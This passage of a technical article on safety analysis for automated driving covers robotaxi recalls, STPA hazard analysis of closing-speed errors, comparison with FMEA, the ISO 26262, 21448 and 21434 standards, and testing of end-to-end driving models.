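The swerves that Uber's and Zoox's software planned relied on opposite assumptions: Uber's would have worked only if the woman stayed where she was, and Zoox's only if the car kept going. Either assumption, used as the default, would therefore prevent one crash and cause the other. It would be safer for the software to check whether a planned manoeuvre still works if the prediction is wrong. If a robotaxi travelling at 20 m/s is 50 m from the driveway, it can stop in its own lane by braking at 4 m/s², whether the other car stops or pulls out. Braking that hard for every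 car that creeps out of a driveway would cause frequent phantom braking, but slowing slightly causes little disruption. Slowing from 20 to 16 m/s cuts the distance needed to stop at 7 m/s² from 29 m to 18 m, and gives the software more time to work out what the other driver intends.

Zoox paused all driverless operation after the crash, then resumed it on 10 April in areas where the top speed was below 40 mph. It updated every vehicle on public roads by 17 April and filed a recall of 270 vehicles. The report says only that the update addressed the issue, so it is unclear whether Zoox made the predictions less confident, improved them or made the planner more cautious.

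Three weeks later, Zoox filed another recall, covering 270 vehicles, because its software could lose track of a person it had detected. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a vehicle that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could start moving without continuing to detect someone lying right next to it. The software stopped tracking the person rather than mispredicting their movement, so the planner had nothing to avoid.

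A more recent case may involve the same kind of error. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, which operates automated cars in Dallas and Austin with a human supervisor in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury. Videos of the crashes show cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow down for slow-moving or stopped vehicles ahead. The agency suspects "inappropriate assertiveness", which could come from misjudging how others will move or from leaving too little room.

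Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) says that the software could carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", and that the updated software restricts lane changes when it detects a potential conflict. The report does not indicate that the software misjudged another vehicle's speed or path. The recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, so it does not explain why some of the cars failed to slow for vehicles ahead.

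## A hazard analysis of the closing-speed estimate

Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox corrected their software after a crash exposed an error. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such errors earlier, by working backwards from a dangerous command to the incorrect information that could cause it. The *STPA Handbook*, by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, explains the method and treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

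One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. The sensors on its landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

### From losses to unsafe commands

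An analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent, here deaths, injuries and damaged vehicles. The next step is to list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Two hazards matter most for braking:

- The vehicle is too close to an object ahead to avoid it.
- The vehicle slows so sharply that traffic behind cannot avoid it.

Causes such as a broken radar do not belong on this list because an analyst who starts from known causes can easily overlook others.

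The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of which controllers command what and what information comes back to them. In a Level 2 car, the driver switches the system on, sets its speed and can brake. The planner commands the brakes and gets information about the road from the tracker. Automatic emergency braking is another controller of the same brakes. The diagram can show conflicts between controllers, such as the competing brake commands that were one reason Uber switched off the Volvo's own system before the Tempe crash. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues drew a control structure for a Level 3 motorway system at the Chinese carmaker FAW and identified 13 hazards.

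For each command, the analyst asks how it could lead to a hazard. The controller might not give the command, give it when it is dangerous or at the wrong strength, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or too late. Leveson and Thomas call these categories provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the situations. Each situation must describe the real state of the road, not the software's estimate of it. Engineers can test "The planner does not brake when a stopped car is 120 m ahead". Yang and colleagues' partial list includes too much or too little control "during unplanned situations while driving", which is too vague to test.

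The last step is to explain why a controller would give the unsafe command. Often its process model is wrong because feedback is missing, wrong, late or misread. Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that the planner has to treat its model of the road as true because it has nothing to check it against. They call a model that differs significantly from reality a "hazardous internal system state". Some difference is unavoidable, since every model lags behind the road a little and every sensor has limited precision.

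### The published cruise-control example

The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes an STPA of adaptive cruise control that applies the same questions to the radar's data. The radar might not provide the relative speed and distance of objects ahead, give the wrong speed for the target vehicle, or provide its data at the wrong time.

Radar data is feedback, not a command. According to the *STPA Handbook*, confusing the two usually makes little difference, because a later step of the analysis finds the same problems. However, an analysis of the radar's output alone would miss errors that arise when software processes the data. The Cruise car that hit a bus in San Francisco had good data on the bus's rear section, but its software predicted the wrong motion. Starting the analysis from the brake command covers both kinds of error.

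The example also groups relative speed with distance, although losing only the speed can be worse than losing both. If both disappear, the software can detect that the object is missing. If the position keeps updating but the closing speed is stuck at zero, the track looks normal, and the planner calculates that no deceleration is needed at any distance.

Leveson and Thomas describe a similar error in aircraft. When an anti-skid system is operating, the wheel-speed reading can briefly drop to zero while the aircraft is still rolling. The braking software may then treat the aircraft as stopped and not brake.

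### "Brake for the object ahead"

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped car in its lane, and its planner can brake at up to 7 m/s². At that rate, the vehicle needs 64 m to stop. The table analyses the command "brake for the object ahead". The limits in the last column are illustrative.

| Unsafe command | Flaw in the process model | Feedback behind it | Testable requirement |
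|---|---|---|---|
| Not given: the planner does not brake, with the car 120 m ahead | Positions are updating, but closing speed is held at zero | Missing: no speed reading arrives, and the software fills in zero | With all speed readings removed, the estimated closing speed must be within 3 m/s of the truth after 0.5 s |
| Given wrongly: the planner brakes at 0.15 m/s² when it needs 3.75 m/s² | The car ahead is moving at 24 m/s | Wrong: the radar's speed reading has wrapped around | With every reading shifted by one repeat interval, the vehicle must still stop short of the car |
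| Given wrongly: the planner brakes hard in an empty lane | A stopped car is in the lane | Misread: the software places an overpass in the lane | Hard braking for an empty lane must happen less than once in 100,000 miles |
| Given too late: the planner brakes when the car is less than 64 m away | The lane is clear | Late: readings wait in a queue, or the tracker waits for more scans | If the car first becomes detectable at 100 m, the brake command must follow within 0.9 s |
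| Stopped too soon: the planner releases the brakes while still closing on the car | The car has left the lane | Misread: glare or spray hides the car, and the software takes this to mean that it has gone | If all detections of the car disappear for 1 s during a stop, braking must not weaken |

The Kalman filter from the earlier example would fail the test for missing speed. If it started with a closing speed of zero, its estimate would still be about 11 m/s too low after half a second. Larger gains would let it pass but would cause more phantom braking, making another requirement harder to meet.

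In the weak-braking example, the radar's readings repeat every 24 m/s, so it reads a closing speed of 30 m/s as 6 m/s. The requirement does not specify a solution, so engineers could unwrap the reading, cross-check it against the change in distance, or buy a radar with a wider speed range.

The 0.9 s limit comes from the stopping distance. If the car becomes detectable at 100 m, the vehicle has 36 m to spare, which it covers in 1.2 s. Brakes that take 0.4 s to build up use about 0.2 s of that, which leaves a small margin above the 0.9 s limit. Under the limits in Uber's developmental system, braking took 1.4 s to build up, which would leave only about 0.5 s to detect the car, estimate its speed and send the command.

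Releasing the brakes is most dangerous late in a stop. Suppose the vehicle has slowed to 22.5 m/s at a steady 3.75 m/s² and has 67.5 m left. If it then releases the brakes for 1 s, it needs 5.6 m/s² to stop in time, and after 1.4 s it needs the full 7 m/s². Later in the same stop, at 15 m/s, it would need the full 7 m/s² after a release of only 0.9 s. Requiring the vehicle to keep braking also has a drawback, because if it brakes for 1 s after the car has gone, it slows by almost 4 m/s unnecessarily.

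The requirement on phantom braking is the hardest to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 miles, a company needs to drive about 300,000 miles without a case.

The planner's rules can also be unsafe even when its process model is correct, as with Ford's 65 mph cut-off. Under STPA, an analyst cannot dismiss a missing command just because a backup exists, since in the worst case the backup fails too. In Ford's case, this rule would have drawn attention to how weak emergency braking was at high speed in the dark when the car ahead was stopped.

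Drivers also have process models, and many Ford owners wrongly expected cruise control to brake for stopped cars. The matching requirement would be that drivers know at what speeds cruise control ignores stopped cars, or that hands-free driving is unavailable at those speeds.

### Comparison with failure-mode analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that works in the opposite direction. An engineer lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail and traces the effects upwards. This works well for a radar that stops sending data, but less well for a radar that cannot measure crossing velocity, where no part has failed.

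In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Thirteen hazards were on both lists, so eight came only from FMEA and nine only from STPA.

The FMEA in this study covered software functions as well as hardware, and it included a wrongly calculated speed for the object ahead. This error scored 4 out of 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives 64 out of a possible 125, and the highest score in the study was 80. The FMEA listed only one cause for the error, a mistake in specifying or programming how the software moves between states. The STPA usually listed more causes for each hazard. For a missing signal about the object ahead, it listed failed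 detection, lost messages, late messages and an incomplete process model.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation, STPA found everything the older methods found and much more. The eight hazards it missed here count against that claim. Sulaman and colleagues also point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out earlier comparisons. Still, one of those earlier analyses, of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, found 19 safety requirements missing from the official analysis documents.

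The comparison by Sulaman and colleagues is weak evidence for either method because a single analyst applied each one. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience and the STPA analyst had five years in research, so some of the differences in results may come from the analysts. Neither analyst found a hazard from human error, although the system relies on a driver to respond to its warnings.

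Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence on the analyst when ChatGPT carried out an STPA of automatic emergency braking. ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone, but it could outperform human experts when the work was carefully divided between it and human analysts. Prompts written for STPA made its answers more relevant but less comprehensive. Today's models are far more capable, so the comparison with experts is out of date.

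STPA also relies on outside knowledge. It prompts the analyst to ask how a speed reading could be wrong, but only someone who knows radar will answer that it could wrap around. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* identifies a related gap. An analyst can include operating conditions, but STPA has no systematic way to find the ones that trigger an error, such as the fog density at which a lidar loses a dark car. STPA's control diagrams can also become hard to use, and Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) observe in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety* that they are complex.

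### Missing probabilities

STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate how often it will happen. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random as hardware does, so assigning them a probability of failure is misleading. Their example is an aircraft battery whose maker calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

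There is good reason not to trust such figures blindly, but a carmaker still needs rates of missed and phantom braking to decide where to set the threshold between them. STPA identifies both hazards but doesn't show where that threshold should be. Analysts can rank hazards by the losses they lead to, but that doesn't separate these two, because both can kill.

Several researchers have tried to add rankings or numbers. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) ranks unsafe commands for electric aircraft that take off vertically. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes work that adds Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one event depends on others. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines STPA with the risk assessment carmakers already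 use. All such methods depend on the quality of the numbers engineers put in.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) takes a different approach, which suits closing speed better because it considers how long an error lasts. One missed detection of a stopped car is harmless if the vehicle can brake a little harder afterwards, but a long series of misses is not. The method starts from a dangerous behaviour, such as an interruption in braking, works back to the sequences of errors that could cause it, and sets a maximum rate for those sequences.

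The braking example shows why the rate should apply to sequences of scans rather than single scans. At ten scans a second, the vehicle at 22.5 m/s could tolerate about 14 missed scans in a row. If the detector missed 10 percent of scans independently, the chance of 14 consecutive misses would be one in 100 trillion. But misses are not independent, because glare that hides a car in one scan usually hides it in the next. If glare hides the car for 2 s, or 20 scans, in one approach out of 10,000, the true rate is one in 10,000, which can't be calculated from the single-scan miss rate alone.

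### What the ISO standards cover

Carmakers divide the causes of a wrong closing speed among three standards.

| Standard and edition | What it covers | Example from the earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software | Tesla's October 2021 update, which broke communication between two chips |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in a system that has no such fault | Lidar that detects a stopped car in fog only at 27 m |
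| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cyberattacks | False radar signals that imitate an approaching car |

According to ISO, ISO 26262 covers both random hardware failures and systematic faults such as programming errors. ISO 21448 distinguishes poor performance, such as a detector that misses too many obstacles, from a poor specification, such as a detection range too short for the roads on which the system operates. Ford's 65 mph rule counts as a poor specification if regulators judge it unsafe. In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness, such as fog or an unusually shaped truck.

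It can be unclear which standard covers software that misinterprets good data. If Cruise's bus software did not do what its specification required, the error was a fault under ISO 26262. If the software followed a specification that overlooked hidden bus sections, the error belongs under ISO 21448. The public recall report does not establish which happened. Engineers therefore need to know what caused a wrong speed before they can tell which standard applies, whereas STPA starts from the command and can include all three kinds of cause. To cover attacks, the analyst also asks whether someone could have forged, delayed or blocked the feedback. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, covers how to combine safety and security work.

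Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and how easily the people involved can avoid it. Monkhouse and colleagues explain that this last rating, controllability, traditionally assumes a driver who is in control and aware of the situation. Automation weakens that assumption, as the two fatal BlueCruise crashes showed, and a robotaxi has no driver. An engineer who rates a missed braking command as easy to control because "the driver will brake" is using an untested process model in the risk assessment.

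### Driving models that store no speed

STPA's search for process-model flaws is harder when the process model is a neural network. An end-to-end driving model learns to drive directly from sensor data. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types. A modular model keeps separate parts for perception, prediction and planning but trains them together, and may still output a speed for each object. A monolithic model is a single network. It may contain no value that engineers can identify as closing speed, in which case they cannot check whether that value is zero, wrapped or out of date.

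The list of unsafe commands still applies, because any model has to control the brakes. Engineers can therefore test whether a model responds correctly to closing speed without finding a stored value for it. In a simulator, they could set the vehicle's speed to 30 m/s and place another car 60 m ahead, travelling at 20, 10 or 0 m/s. The necessary braking is 0.8, 3.3 and 7.5 m/s² respectively. If the command barely changes, the model is not using closing speed properly. The vehicle's own speed should stay the same in each test, because otherwise the model might pass by braking harder whenever the vehicle is travelling fast.

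Such a test reveals the error but not its cause. Kou and colleagues argue that ordinary STPA hides errors in the model's internal parts by treating the model as one controller, and that it examines only the vehicle in operation. Their version also covers how developers collect driving scenarios, prepare data, and train and verify the model. Unsafe actions then include developers' decisions, such as training on too little data from high-speed driving in bad weather.

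The hazard analysis covered a Level 3 motorway system. One unsafe action was failing to resolve conflicting sensor data at high speed, and its causes included poor calibration and always favouring one sensor. The system is therefore required to assess each sensor's reliability continuously. The proposed safeguards also include separate monitors for the vehicle's own motion, its perception and its planned path. If a monitor detects a problem, the response can range from asking the driver to take over to switching the system off.

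Extending the analysis to training data is an improvement, because RadarOSV's errors with crossing cars probably came partly from its training data, and an analysis of the finished vehicle alone might not trace them there. But some of Kou and colleagues' requirements, such as optimising the network's architecture, are goals rather than tests. None of the 14 unsafe actions in the paper explicitly concerns a wrong closing speed. The framework covers only modular models, and its authors leave to future work both numerical measures of safety and alignment with ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 ISO document on AI in road vehicles. They also judged for themselves which hazards ordinary STPA would have missed, rather than having a separate team apply it to the same system.

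*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, and also has to reinterpret its steps for a trained network.

Engineers can try to recover the missing closing speed by training a small extra network to estimate it from the driving model's internal signals. A wrong estimate may mean that the model misjudged the approach, but a correct one does not prove that the model uses the same information when it brakes. A separate monitor avoids this problem by calculating closing speed from radar or lidar and comparing the necessary braking with the model's command. But the monitor has its own process model, which can hold a closing speed at zero or accept a wrapped reading, so it needs the same analysis.
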